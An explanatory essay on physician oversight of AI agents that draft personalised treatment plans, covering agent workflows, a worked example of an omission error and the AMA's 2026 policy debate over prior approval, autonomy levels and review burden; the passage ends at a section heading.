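# Physician oversight of AI agents that write personalised treatment plans

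## What the agents do and what physician review can mean

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and chooses its own actions, such as searching a record or preparing an order. Some medical agents write treatment plans. A treatment plan, which hospitals also call a care plan or treatment pathway, is the set of drugs, tests, referrals and follow-up proposed for one patient. The agent gathers the patient's records, compares them with clinical guidelines (published recommendations for treating a given condition) and drafts the plan.

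Most clinical leaders will not let an AI agent's treatment plan take effect until a licensed physician has reviewed it and taken responsibility for the decision. Critics say this review often misses errors. Others would let agents act alone on narrow decisions, and some US states already let AI make a few prescribing decisions with less review. The strength of each position depends a good deal on what the agent has done before the review and exactly what the physician sees.

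### How an agent differs from an alert or a chatbot

Hospitals have long used clinical decision support, which is software that informs or advises clinicians but leaves the decision to them. The oldest kind uses if-then rules written by experts. For example, if a doctor orders ibuprofen for a patient on a blood thinner, a warning appears. Later systems feed scans, notes and laboratory results into a trained model and return a prediction or a risk score. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (2026), describe many of these as single-step tools that take in data, return one output and do nothing further. A chatbot's answer is longer and more flexible than an alert, but the chatbot also only produces text.

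Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, describe an agent as running in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until it finishes the task, stops, or hands the task to a person. In their example of a colonoscopy referral, a chatbot-style assistant might draft the scheduling message, while an agent could find the eligible patient, check that the paperwork is complete, contact the patient, book a slot and send the preparation instructions, with no person involved unless it flags a problem. Dinc and Ardic give a more clinical example, in which an agent with the goal "optimize anticoagulation for this patient" can retrieve the guidelines, estimate the bleeding risk, check for drug interactions and recommend a monitoring schedule.

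Ardic (2026), a short review of clinical agents, classes human oversight as a deployment safeguard rather than a capability of the agent. An agent will not wait for a doctor to review its plan unless someone builds that step in.

Clinicians seem to naturally distinguish consulting a tool from delegating part of a workflow. Physicians and nurses made this distinction in interviews for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026), although the interviewers had not made it in their briefing.

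Products on the market so far mostly do the early part of the job. In August 2026, Epic, a large American maker of electronic health record software, announced Ergo Visit, which compiles and summarises a patient's information for an outpatient appointment. Hughes (2026) reported in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* that one health system, Ochsner Health in Louisiana, had gone live with it and that five physicians elsewhere were piloting it. According to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, an online guide for academic medical centres, another Epic tool can query clinical data by itself and fill in sets of orders in advance, and some inbox tools can send replies to patients. In October, Epic began letting its agents retrieve information and perform tasks in other companies' applications, as Landi (2026) reported in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party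 apps*.

Research systems go further. Roberts and Kowalczyk cite MIRA, an agent that took patient histories, ordered and interpreted tests, and drew up treatment plans in a simulated record system. Its developers called for real-world validation before it was used in practice.

### How an agent arrives at a plan

A hypothetical 68-year-old woman has heart failure, type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. Her heart's main pumping chamber ejects 32% of its blood with each beat, well below normal, and her kidneys filter at a moderately reduced rate. She takes a beta-blocker, a diuretic and a diabetes drug, but no ACE inhibitor or angiotensin receptor blocker (ARB), two related classes of heart and blood pressure drug. Her cardiology clinic asks an agent to review her heart failure treatment.

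The agent begins by collecting records. In *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) built a test environment at Stanford University that shows what this involves. They loaded real patient records, with identifying details removed, onto a server that uses FHIR, the data standard that the major record vendors support. They then gave agents 14 tools. Some tools read the problem list, laboratory results, medication orders, past procedures and clinical notes. Others write to the record, creating a prescription, a test order, a referral, an appointment or a message to the patient. The tasks, which the team adapted from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists, took 27 tool calls on average.

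The agent never receives the record as a whole. Liu and colleagues put this formally by treating each task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. The full record is the state. At turn $t$ the agent picks a tool call $a_t$ on the basis of its instructions and the results of its earlier calls, $o_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}$, and the environment returns a new result, $o_t$. A fact that no search has returned is in the state but in none of the observations, so it cannot affect what the agent does next. (Human doctors work through a record in much the same way, as the team remarks.)

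For the woman with heart failure, the agent searches the clinic's own system and retrieves her problem list, a year of blood tests, her active medications, the last three cardiology notes and an allergy list with the entry "no known drug allergies".

Next, the agent has to reconcile what it found, because records disagree. The hospital's discharge letter may give one dose of the diuretic and the pharmacy list another. An estimate of kidney function based on creatinine may differ from one based on a protein called cystatin C, and *PhysicianBench* grades agents on noticing that discrepancy, among other skills. The agent can reconcile only the documents it has, so it will miss a contradiction between the clinic's allergy list and a document it hasn't received from another hospital's system.

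The agent then looks up the relevant guidelines. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) describes how AMIE, a research system from Google, does this. Its library held 627 guideline documents, about 10.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a language model reads), more than the model could take in at once. For each patient, the agent therefore writes up to five search queries, matches them against short abstracts of the documents and loads the best matches in full, about six on average. A patient with several diseases may need at least one guideline for each, so the woman in the example needs three or more, and their advice must not conflict.

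Designers differ on how the agent should apply the guidelines to the patient. In AMIE, the language model analyses the patient, sets objectives, then plans each step and cites a source for it, always in that order. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) introduces MedDEx, in which the model only extracts the relevant facts from the patient's record and writes up the result, while deterministic software applies the guideline's rules to those facts. The same facts therefore always lead to the same guideline decision, which cannot be assumed when a language model applies the rules.

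AMIE then writes four draft plans and merges them into one, with a citation for each recommendation. Its developers aimed for a response within a minute. Tae Hyun Hwang of Vanderbilt University Medical Center has instead built a chain of four cancer agents, described in *Eye on AI* from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). One agent assembles candidate treatments from guidelines, off-label evidence and current trials. The last combines human and AI assessments in a "virtual tumor board" for the oncologist, who makes the decision. Hwang's system is not yet in clinical use.

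Last, the agent writes what is needed to carry out the plan: a prescription in the format the pharmacy's system accepts, an order for a blood test, and a message to the patient. For the woman in the example, it prepares an order for sacubitril/valsartan, a combination drug for heart failure, at 24/26 mg twice a day. It adds a blood test for potassium and creatinine two weeks later, sets the dose to double after two to four weeks if she tolerates it, and writes a short message explaining the new tablets.

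### A mistake that does not appear on the page

The plan looks good, and one can check it line by line. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)-approved label for sacubitril/valsartan, *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (revised April 2024), covers chronic heart failure in adults, with the clearest benefit in patients whose hearts eject less blood than normal. Her condition fits that description. The usual starting dose is 49/51 mg, but patients not already taking an ACE inhibitor or an ARB start at half that, which is the dose the agent chose. The drug can raise potassium, and diabetes adds to the risk, so the blood test belongs in the plan too.

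Six years earlier, however, a different hospital treated the woman for angioedema that came on while she was taking lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor. Angioedema is a sudden swelling beneath the skin, often of the lips, tongue or throat, and it can kill if it reaches the larynx. The note is in that hospital's system, which the agent never searched. The FDA label lists a history of angioedema related to an ACE inhibitor or ARB as a contraindication, meaning that the patient must not take the drug.

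A physician who reads only the plan cannot find this error. The drug suits the diagnosis, the dose is correct for a patient with her recent medications, and the citations lead to real guidelines that recommend the treatment. This is an omission error, meaning that the plan is wrong because it leaves out a relevant fact. Errors of commission, such as a tenfold overdose, are easier to notice because the wrong number is on the page.

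One faint clue is that she takes neither an ACE inhibitor nor an ARB, though patients with heart failure, diabetes and kidney disease usually have one somewhere in their history. An experienced cardiologist might ask why. But the plan presents this as the reason for a lower dose, which is a good reason, and a busy reader could easily accept it without asking further.

Better citations would not help much. *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) proposes agents that prepare packages of work for clinicians, with every item linked to its source. These links are useful because they let the physician check what the agent used, but they cannot lead to a note that the agent did not open. MedDEx's rule software would not catch the problem either, because it would apply the angioedema rule correctly to the value "no history of angioedema" and approve the drug every time.

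A log of the agent's searches could expose the mistake. Roberts and Kowalczyk argue that an agent works too fast for anyone to watch, so people have to supervise it through the log of its steps. In this case, the log would show several searches of the clinic's system and none of any other hospital's. But a physician would have to open the log and notice that an entry was missing.

This failure differs from automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. The physician who reads only the plan has no contradicting information. A physician would be showing automation bias if they had read the old note, or had heard the woman say at her last visit that a blood pressure tablet once made her tongue swell, and still signed the order. The remedies differ because the first physician needs more information, whereas the second already has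 it and gives it too little weight.

### Prior approval, later review and escalation

Prior approval means that a physician must authorise each plan before it reaches the patient or anyone carries it out. In the example, the order for sacubitril/valsartan waits in a queue and goes to the pharmacy only after a cardiologist signs it. The rule sets when the physician acts but not what the physician must check first. One cardiologist might sign after reading the plan for twenty seconds, while another might telephone the woman and ask about past reactions to drugs. Both have given prior approval, but probably only the telephone call would have prevented her from being given the drug.

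Asynchronous review is prior approval that the physician gives some time after the agent's work, without watching it live. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account, describing a version of AMIE adapted for this kind of review. The system interviews the patient by text chat but may not give individual medical advice, defined as any diagnosis or recommendation tailored to that patient. A separate agent checks every reply and can remove such advice before the patient reads it. After the interview, the system writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient.

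A primary care physician later opens the case on a screen that the team designed with ten outpatient doctors. The full interview transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message to the right. The physician can edit both the note and the message, then either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation with the patient. Vedadi and colleagues compare this to senior doctors co-signing prescriptions and referrals from nurse practitioners or junior physicians.

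If an agent had interviewed the woman with heart failure and she had mentioned the swollen tongue, her words would be in the transcript on the left of the screen even if the note in the middle left them out. An agent that works only from records gives the reviewer no transcript to check, and the woman is not there to ask when the cardiologist opens the case. Notes of this kind do omit information. Vedadi and colleagues illustrate their screen with a real output from their study, and they point out that its note failed to mention that the patient might need hospital care.

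Under retrospective review, a physician checks all decisions, or a sample of them, after they have taken effect. The pharmacy fills the order and the woman starts the tablets. If the clinic checks one case in ten at random, there is a 10% chance that anyone reviews hers, and the review may come after the swelling. A later reviewer has the advantage of knowing the outcome, which helps later patients but not this woman. An emergency visit for a swollen throat would implicate the drug, and a run of such cases could reveal that the agent never searches outside records, which a single approval would be unlikely to show.

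According to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, human oversight is most valuable before actions with serious or irreversible consequences, rather than as a nominal check at the end. A first dose that could close a patient's airway is such an action. Repeat potassium tests don't carry that kind of risk, so checking a sample of them afterwards may be enough.

When an agent escalates a case, it stops and hands the case to a clinician. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (2026) recommends explicit thresholds, based on how much harm an error could do, to determine which actions an agent may execute automatically, which a clinician must confirm and which the agent must escalate. The handover also needs to be designed. In the scheme of *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (2026), the case goes to a designated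 reviewer who must respond within a set time. If nobody confirms receipt, a backup escalation follows, and the agent's permissions stay restricted in the meantime.

Whether the agent stops then depends on the trigger. If it had retrieved the other hospital's note, the conflict between "no known drug allergies" and "angioedema on lisinopril" would be an obvious reason to stop. In the example it doesn't have the note, so it finds no conflict and continues. A designer could also make missing information a trigger, so that the agent stops when a patient with heart failure has no ACE inhibitor or ARB on record and no documented reason, or when nobody has searched the records of other hospitals. Either trigger would have caught the mistake, but someone has to think of it beforehand.

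### Five levels of clinical autonomy

The forms of review describe what the physician does. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, November 2026) instead classifies what the software may do, using a five-level scale. The table below uses the paper's names for the levels, and the right-hand column applies each level to the invented patient.

| Level | Name | What it could mean for the woman with heart failure |
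|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The agent summarises her records and latest test results. |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The agent suggests sacubitril/valsartan. A physician who agrees writes the order. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The agent prepares the order. The pharmacy receives it only after a physician authorises it. |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The agent orders her repeat potassium test within limits that the clinic set in advance. No physician approves that particular test. |
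| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The agent adjusts her heart failure drugs over several months as new results arrive. |

Liu and Liu stress two boundaries on this scale. They call the one between A1 and A2 the action-enablement boundary, and an agent crosses it when it begins to prepare actions that a computer can carry out. A physician still decides at both levels, but at A1 the physician has to choose the drug and type the dose, which takes some thought. At A2 the physician only has to click to approve a finished order. Liu and Liu therefore require that the authorisation at A2 be explicit, informed and specific to the case. The cardiologist who signs for sacubitril/valsartan after reading only the plan has given explicit authorisation for this one patient. It is much more doubtful that the authorisation was informed, because the cardiologist did not know which records the agent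 had searched.

The delegation boundary separates A2 from A3. Beyond it, the agent may take delegated actions, which are actions taken without a physician approving the particular case at the time. Physicians can still be heavily involved. A clinic's doctors might spend weeks deciding which patients qualify for automatic potassium tests, how often to test them, and above what result the agent must escalate. They would then have approved a rule, but nobody would have reviewed this woman's case before the agent ordered her test. Prior approval, whether live or asynchronous, keeps an action at A2. At A3, the main remaining forms of physician review are retrospective review and escalation.

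Liu and Liu classify each pairing of a task with an action, in the workflow where a hospital uses it, so a single agent can operate at several levels of autonomy at once. The same software might summarise the woman's records at A0, hold her prescription at A2 and order her blood test at A3. A hospital that reports having "a physician in the loop" has therefore not yet made clear which actions that covers. In Liu and Liu's view, a task can properly stay at A1 or A2 instead of moving up the scale. For any action that a hospital does delegate, they would have it record the agent's permissions and set out the evidence that the arrangement is safe.

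## The case for a physician approving every plan

The American Medical Association (AMA), which brings together more than 190 state and specialty medical societies, is the most prominent supporter of prior approval for treatment plans. Its House of Delegates adopted policies in June 2026 stating that AI should assist physicians and should not make decisions autonomously. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, was blunter in August: "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop" (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). That autumn, Johnetta Blakely, an oncology leader, argued that the physician should make the final click on an order. That click keeps the order at level A2 on Liu and Liu's scale.

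Supporters give several reasons for the rule. Some would weaken if agents improved or hospitals collected better evidence, while others would apply even to an agent that never made a mistake.

### Someone who answers for the decision

A physician who approves a treatment plan can be held accountable for it. If the woman with heart failure takes the sacubitril/valsartan and her throat swells, she or her family can ask the cardiologist who signed the order to explain the decision, and a state medical board can investigate the cardiologist and suspend their licence. An agent can also produce an explanation, but it has no licence for a board to suspend. The AMA's framework *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (August 2026) lists accountability among the things patients will still need from physicians because "technology alone cannot" provide them.

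The need for a responsible person doesn't by itself require a physician to sign every plan, because someone else could take responsibility. A clinic's medical director is already responsible for standing orders, under which nurses give vaccines without asking a doctor about each patient. Under existing AMA policy, which Tyroch (2026) reprints in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability when those systems fail.

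The need for accountability comes closer to requiring a physician's approval of every plan if the person who answers for a plan must also have known about the case and been able to stop the order. A medical director who first hears of a patient after the ambulance has left can apologise and change the clinic's rules, but never had the chance to decide differently for her, as the cardiologist who signed her plan did. This standard is demanding, though, because a cardiologist who signs after twenty seconds has the power to stop the order but doesn't know enough to use it.

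### Facts missing from the chart

The August framework makes physicians responsible for decisions that reflect "each patient's unique circumstances, preferences, and goals", but much of this never reaches the medical record because nobody thinks to write it down. A cardiologist who has talked with the woman could know what her record leaves out. She might live alone and have fallen twice since the spring, which matters for a drug that lowers blood pressure. She might have no way of getting to the laboratory in two weeks, in which case the plan's potassium test won't happen and the drug is riskier than it looks. Or she might have decided that she would rather feel steady on her feet than take every tablet the guidelines recommend.

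Philip Bernard chairs the Texas Medical Association's committee on health information technology and AI. In Pierce's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, he predicts that replacing physicians' decisions with those of autonomous agents will lead to "the breakdown of the patient-physician relationship". He wants a physician "actively engaged" in every kind of clinical decision, which requires more than signing a plan.

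This reason supports a narrower rule than requiring approval from any licensed physician. A doctor in another city who works through a queue of plans has never met the woman and reads roughly what the agent read. Only a physician who has spoken to her, or who calls her, adds the missing facts. An agent could collect some of them by interviewing her, as AMIE does with its patients by text chat. It is hard to guess whether she would tell the agent as much, because some people confide more in a doctor they have known for years, while others find typing easier.

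Fragmented records are a separate problem. The note about the woman's angioedema existed, but it was in another hospital's system. A physician can ask her where else she has had treatment and then call that hospital. Records can also contain errors. Many physicians now use AI to write their notes, and the AMA's delegates adopted a policy in June that highly recommends training first. The reason, according to *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026), is that an error introduced by the software could stay in the record and interfere with later care. An agent that drafts a plan from such a note has little information that would reveal the error, while the physician who was in the room might remember that the patient said something else.

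Prior approval helps with both problems only when the physician has a source of information other than the plan. Fragmented records may also become a weaker reason for requiring approval as vendors connect their systems and agents search more of them. The patient's circumstances and wishes would still be a reason, because sharing records does not help when a conversation was never recorded.

### Thin evidence and agents that are hard to monitor

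A report from the AMA's Council on Science and Public Health, introduced at the June meeting, found that the long-term effect of AI on patient outcomes is still unknown. As Henry describes it, the council saw promise in AI for keeping up with new research and organising large amounts of information. But it also listed as concerns opaque reasoning, inconsistent standards of transparency and the risk that generative models produce false information. Supporters of prior approval conclude that a physician should check each plan until agents have been shown to work well.

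Supporters can argue that physician approval is needed while evidence is thin because an agent's mistake can affect far more patients than one doctor's. This is their best answer to the objection that thin evidence favours neither side, since an unproven agent might turn out to be better than the doctors who check it. A cardiologist with a blind spot harms some of their own patients, while an agent that never searches outside records will miss the same kind of history in every clinic that installs it, from the first day. When nobody knows how often such faults occur, it is reasonable to want a second, different kind of check between the agent and the patient.

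Agents also change after testing. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported a concern that assessments of agents will quickly go out of date because the agents update and refine their own approach. A favourable trial of the version a hospital bought in spring may therefore be weak evidence about the version running in autumn. Prior approval depends less on the old trial, because the physician judges the plan the current version wrote.

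It would be difficult, though possible in principle, for a hospital to rely instead on monitoring its agents closely and detecting a decline in quality from the pattern of results. According to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, an agent's failures happen faster than a clinician's misreading of an AI recommendation, are harder to trace, and are more likely to lead to further harm before anyone notices. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, from the same online guide, warns that an academic medical centre with one set of AI rules for clinical care, research, teaching and business may make them too loose to ensure proper oversight of clinical AI.

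Under existing AMA policy, practices and hospitals should not use AI whose risks they cannot mitigate. A hospital that can't monitor an agent centrally but still wants to use it can have each physician check the plans for their own patients. This is a reasonable stopgap but a poor way to learn how the agent performs, because nobody sees more than a few of the cases.

Some AMA members want to add retrospective review, which a hospital could run alongside prior approval. A resolution put forward in April 2026 for the AMA's annual meeting (AMA, 2026) called for regular meetings, perhaps weekly or monthly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care had involved AI recommendations and to look for delayed consequences of earlier treatment.

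### What patients expect

Whyte also appeals to what patients want. In the Axios interview, Whyte doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. The August framework similarly calls trust the foundation of medical practice and describes the physician as the person who helps patients interpret information and live with uncertainty.

Neither the framework nor Whyte's remark is based on a poll of patients. Chest pain in an emergency room is also about the most favourable example for this argument. A frightened person who may be having a heart attack wants a human there, but someone refilling a prescription for the same blood pressure tablet they have taken for nine years might care more about getting it today. Patients' expectations probably vary with the decision, and they may change as people get used to AI.

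If patients do expect a doctor to decide, a woman who sees her cardiologist's name on a prescription will assume that the cardiologist thought about her case. Prior approval respects that assumption only if the cardiologist did. Existing AMA policy partly addresses this problem through disclosure. Under that policy, practices should tell patients at the start when they are dealing directly with AI, and should record in the chart any use of AI that directly affects care. Patients should also be able to ask for a further review by a licensed clinician when AI affects a medical decision.

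### What the AMA adopted in 2026

AMA documents from 2026 include both proposals by individual members and policies that the House of Delegates adopted. The proposals tend to be stricter than the adopted policies. Neither is law, but an adopted policy states the association's position and often commits it to lobby for legislation.

The standing policy on AI, which was in force before the year's debates, requires "specified qualified human intervention points" in clinical decisions that AI influences. A qualified human is a licensed physician with the training to provide the same service without AI, so a licence alone would not qualify a dermatologist to approve the heart failure plan. As the possible harm to the patient increases, the physician's judgment should come earlier in the process. For a drug that could close the woman's airway, the cardiologist might decide which hospitals' records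 the agent must search before it drafts anything.

In March, Roxanne Tyroch, a physician, submitted a resolution to the AMA's section for doctors in private practice. It asked the AMA to write two model laws, which are draft bills that state legislators can copy. The first would declare that AI may not serve as "a prescriptive or care management substitute for a physician". The second would stop the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license doctors, from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". Tyroch cited recent events, including a Utah pilot that lets Doctronic's software renew prescriptions independently, a bill in Congress on letting FDA-approved AI prescribe drugs, and a model bill for an autonomous AI provider from the Cicero Institute, a policy group in Texas.

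By June, the AMA (2026) handbook for the annual meeting listed two proposals, "Prohibiting the Independent Practice of Medicine by Artificial Intelligence" and "Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice". The Texas Medical Association had approved a policy against AI as an independent diagnostic or prescriptive tool and had asked the Texas delegates to seek a similar national policy. According to Pierce, that request led to the policy the AMA then adopted.

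The adopted text is milder than a prohibition. It directs the AMA to seek laws and regulations for autonomous and semiautonomous AI in diagnosis, prescribing, care management and other functions. Under those laws, as Henry reports, such tools would have to:

- work as part of a physician-led team and at the direction of the treating physician;
- respect continuity of care and good practice when patients move between providers;
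- have transparent data, open to audit, that demonstrate safety and efficacy;
- be subject to appropriate regulation, including on liability and documentation;
- follow the AMA's existing AI policy.

The delegates used stronger language about insurers, opposing autonomous or semiautonomous AI as a substitute for physician review when a health plan decides whether to cover a treatment. They set conditions for its use in clinical care, and on licensing they only ordered a study of how such systems might be regulated and licensed and how this would affect the profession.

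At its interim meeting in November, the AMA adopted a policy against licensing AI as a physician. In a press release, it distinguished AI as a tool that supports healthcare from the practice of medicine. In another, it announced a liability framework in which it called for clear accountability.

Between those two meetings, in October, the AMA published a governance framework for agents that perform clinical functions. It starts from the principle that such agents need supporting evidence and must keep performing well, which Bruce (2026) summarises in the title *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*. The framework applies this principle through four questions. Vaidya (2026) explains in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* that they focus on which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does. According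 to Bruce, the AMA also uses the questions to guide its thinking on liability and licensure.

For the woman's repeat potassium test, the task would be to order one blood test. The permitted situation might be that the patient's kidney function has been stable and the last potassium result was normal. The accountable person could be the cardiologist who started the drug. Adjusting her medicines over several months would be a much broader task and would require defining more situations and collecting more evidence.

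The word "earn" implies that an agent may one day have this authority. This is compatible with the November policy, because an agent could gain permission for particular tasks, under a physician's direction, without ever holding a licence of its own.

The AMA does not quite demand approval for every plan. A physician who sets limits in advance and lets the agent order tests within them could fairly claim that the agent works "at the direction of the treating physician". The standing policy says that "with few exceptions" there should generally be a qualified human who is "capable of intervening or overriding", which is a weaker requirement than approval. A stricter clause bars AI tools from creating records, communications or other content on a physician's behalf without that physician's "consent and final review". A prescription in a physician's name or a message to the patient would seem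 to fall under this clause, but an order that an agent places under a clinic-wide protocol might not.

### How widely physicians share the view

The AMA's delegates speak for organised medicine, not for every doctor. The association also has an interest in the outcome, since requiring physicians to approve each plan protects their work and income. Its arguments may still be right, but a vote by its delegates is weaker evidence of what careful clinicians think than a good survey would be.

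In the AMA's 2026 survey, 81% of physicians said they used AI professionally, about double the share in 2023, according to JUCM, the Journal of Urgent Care Medicine. That figure covers any professional use, such as having AI write up visit notes or asking it to choose between two drugs, so it doesn't measure how many physicians have let an agent act alone.

Physicians can rely on AI all day and still insist on signing every order before it is carried out. The clinicians in the interviews described earlier made a similar distinction between consulting a tool and delegating part of their work to it. In the June policies, the delegates likewise recommended training for AI that helps write notes but demanded physician direction for AI that prescribes or manages care.

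The evidence that most clinical leaders favour prior approval therefore comes mainly from medical associations' policies and individual leaders' public statements. These sources are consistent, but they don't show what percentage of leaders favour it, and they probably overrepresent people who feel strongly enough to speak.

### Delay and the shortage of physicians

The main objection to prior approval is that waiting for a doctor also harms patients. An agent can write plans much faster than a physician can check them. If a careful check takes five minutes, a physician can review 12 plans in an hour a day. If the agent drafts 40 a day for that physician's patients, 28 more people will be waiting each evening. One-minute checks would clear the queue but leave no time to telephone anyone. In places with few doctors, the choice may be between an agent's plan now and no plan for months.

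Zeke Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, and colleagues go further in an opinion essay published in August in the medical journal *JAMA*. Owens reports that they argue generative AI already "rivals or outperforms" doctors at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing diagnostic tests, prescribing, and managing chronic disease. They add that keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse, and predict that superior autonomous AI will be ready for some medical workflows, "maybe many", by 2030. If they are right, holding a plan for a physician's approval delays care that is better than the physician would have given.

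Whyte replied that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, and that AI tools "augment" a practice that is "an art". This does little to answer the objection, because if patients treated by an autonomous agent lived longer, few would mind whether its work counted as medicine.

Supporters have better replies. One is that the essay forecasts what AI will be able to do in some workflows, while the AMA's council was describing the evidence on outcomes as it stands. A hospital deciding what to do this year has to go by the evidence it has. (Physicians' own record at catching an agent's errors is a further question, and the answer could weaken this reply.)

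Another reply is that physicians are scarce partly because of how they spend their time. The August framework predicts that AI will redistribute work among physicians, other clinicians, patients and technology, with physicians focusing on tasks where their expertise is most valuable. If agents took over note-writing, scheduling and searching old records, doctors would have more hours for decisions. Even Tyroch's resolution, one of the strictest proposals of the year, says AI can help primary care doctors in rural areas offer care similar to that in cities. In that arrangement, the physician stays in charge and sees more patients. How much time this would free is uncertain, and practices may well fill it with extra appointments instead of careful review.

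At an event in December 2025, Whyte warned that too much regulation will decrease action and that too little could put patients at risk (*Healthcare AI is ‘happening now’*, Becker's Hospital Review).

Whether waiting for review or skipping it is more harmful depends on the decision. The woman with heart failure would lose very little by waiting a day for her first dose of sacubitril/valsartan, and a cardiologist who used that time to ask about past reactions could save her life. Asynchronous review need not take much longer than that. But if the nearest cardiologist had a three-month backlog and nobody else could review the plan, the delay would be dangerous because her heart failure would go undertreated.

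For her repeat potassium test, though, requiring a physician's signature adds more risk than it removes. A needless blood test does her almost no harm, but a late one could let a dangerous rise in potassium go unnoticed. The AMA's standing policy is that oversight should be proportionate to the harm a system could do. On that principle, a supporter could let the agent order the test and still insist that a physician approve the drug.

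## The case that physician approval gives weak protection

Prior approval protects patients only if the physician who signs a plan can judge it. *Clinician in the loop*, an essay by David Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) in the medical journal *The BMJ*, argues that physicians often can't. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. The essay argues that this moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who are already at the limits of their time and attention and cannot see how the software reached its answer. It calls it a "fragile assumption" that doctors can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex AI systems.

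The shift happens partly because of how companies classify their products. If the software only advises and a doctor decides, any harm appears to follow from the doctor's decision. Developers also have a commercial reason to sell software as advisory. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, note that a system positioned as clinical support reaches the market more cheaply and quickly than one positioned as diagnostic. Some tools reach doctors without any regulator's review, so the doctor may be the only independent check on them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues cite general-purpose generative AI in primary care and risk scores that hospitals develop for their own emergency departments.

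### The thyroid nodule

In the essay's main example, an endocrinologist sees a nodule on a patient's thyroid ultrasound that looks like a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the warning, the patient may have a biopsy and further care they don't need. If the doctor overrides it, they must document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool is then proved right, the patient's cancer will have gone untreated for longer and the doctor may be liable for the delay.

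The doctor would need to know the tool's error rates to choose well, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that missing a cancer is 50 times as bad for the patient as an unnecessary biopsy, so a biopsy is worthwhile when the chance of cancer is above 2%. From the ultrasound alone, the doctor puts the chance at 1%. The tool flags 90% of cancers. If it also flags 20% of harmless nodules, its warning raises the chance of cancer to about 4.3%, and the patient should have the biopsy. If it flags 50% of harmless nodules, the chance rises only to about 1.8%, and the patient is better off without one.

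The right choice therefore depends on the tool's false alarm rate in patients like this one, which the doctor may well not know. Thyroid ultrasound tools have not yet been shown to improve care, as the endocrinologist Naykky Singh Ospina explained at a conference in June 2026. Horvath adds in *Realizing the Promise* that developers trained many of these tools mainly on the most common type of thyroid cancer, so clinicians worry about their accuracy for rarer types.

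Legal risk makes the doctor more inclined to accept the warning, because a missed cancer looks worse when the record shows that the doctor dismissed a warning. If the doctor therefore weighs a missed cancer twice as heavily, the threshold for a biopsy falls from 2% to 1%, and the patient has the biopsy whichever false alarm rate is correct. Physicians in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) described how such worries might change their documentation and the steps they take to protect themselves from lawsuits.

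The endocrinologist had examined the nodule, but a cardiologist approving a queue of heart failure plans may have no findings of their own to compare with the agent's, so the disagreement that creates the dilemma might never arise. A cardiologist who does disagree has to explain in the record why a patient isn't getting a drug that the guidelines recommend.

### Three hundred plans a week

Suppose an agent drafts 300 plans a week for one physician to approve. Checking them takes 25 hours at five minutes each, well over half of a 40-hour week, but only five hours at one minute each. A clinic that bought the agent to save time will find it hard to spare the physician's time for the longer checks.

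A one-minute check is a different kind of task from a five-minute check. If a plan and its supporting summary total 600 words and the physician reads 240 words a minute, reading everything once takes two and a half minutes. A five-minute check leaves another two and a half minutes to look through the agent's search log or open an old letter. In a one-minute check, the physician can read less than half of the text.

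Disagreeing also takes longer than agreeing. If one plan in ten needs a correction and each correction takes ten extra minutes, a physician reviewing 300 plans spends five hours on corrections, on top of the five hours spent on one-minute checks. A physician who has fallen behind can save those extra five hours by approving everything. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a similar problem with existing tools, which often shift the burden from drafting to reviewing and make approval the bottleneck. According to a report excerpted by Patient Safety Learning, Sri Adusumalli, the chief health information officer of Penn Medicine, told a panel that relying on humans in the loop for safety is "not sustainable" because people are terrible at vigilance and "there are not enough humans".

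Now suppose that nine of the 300 plans contain a serious error, and that physicians catch six of them with five-minute checks but three with one-minute checks. The longer checks prevent three additional serious errors a week but take 20 more hours, or nearly seven hours per error. The extra time could easily be worth it for dangerous drugs, but in most clinics it would have to come out of patients' appointments.

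With only five hours, the physician could instead give five minutes each to 60 plans and let the other 240 through unread. If the clinic chooses the 60 at random, they will contain 1.8 of the errors on average, and the physician will catch 1.2. One-minute checks of all 300 plans would catch three. Careful checks of a fifth of the plans catch more than that only if the clinic can choose a fifth that contains more than half of the errors. The clinic may be able to do this for errors involving risky drugs or unusual doses. It is much harder for omission errors, because a plan based on an incomplete search can look routine.

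### The moral crumple zone

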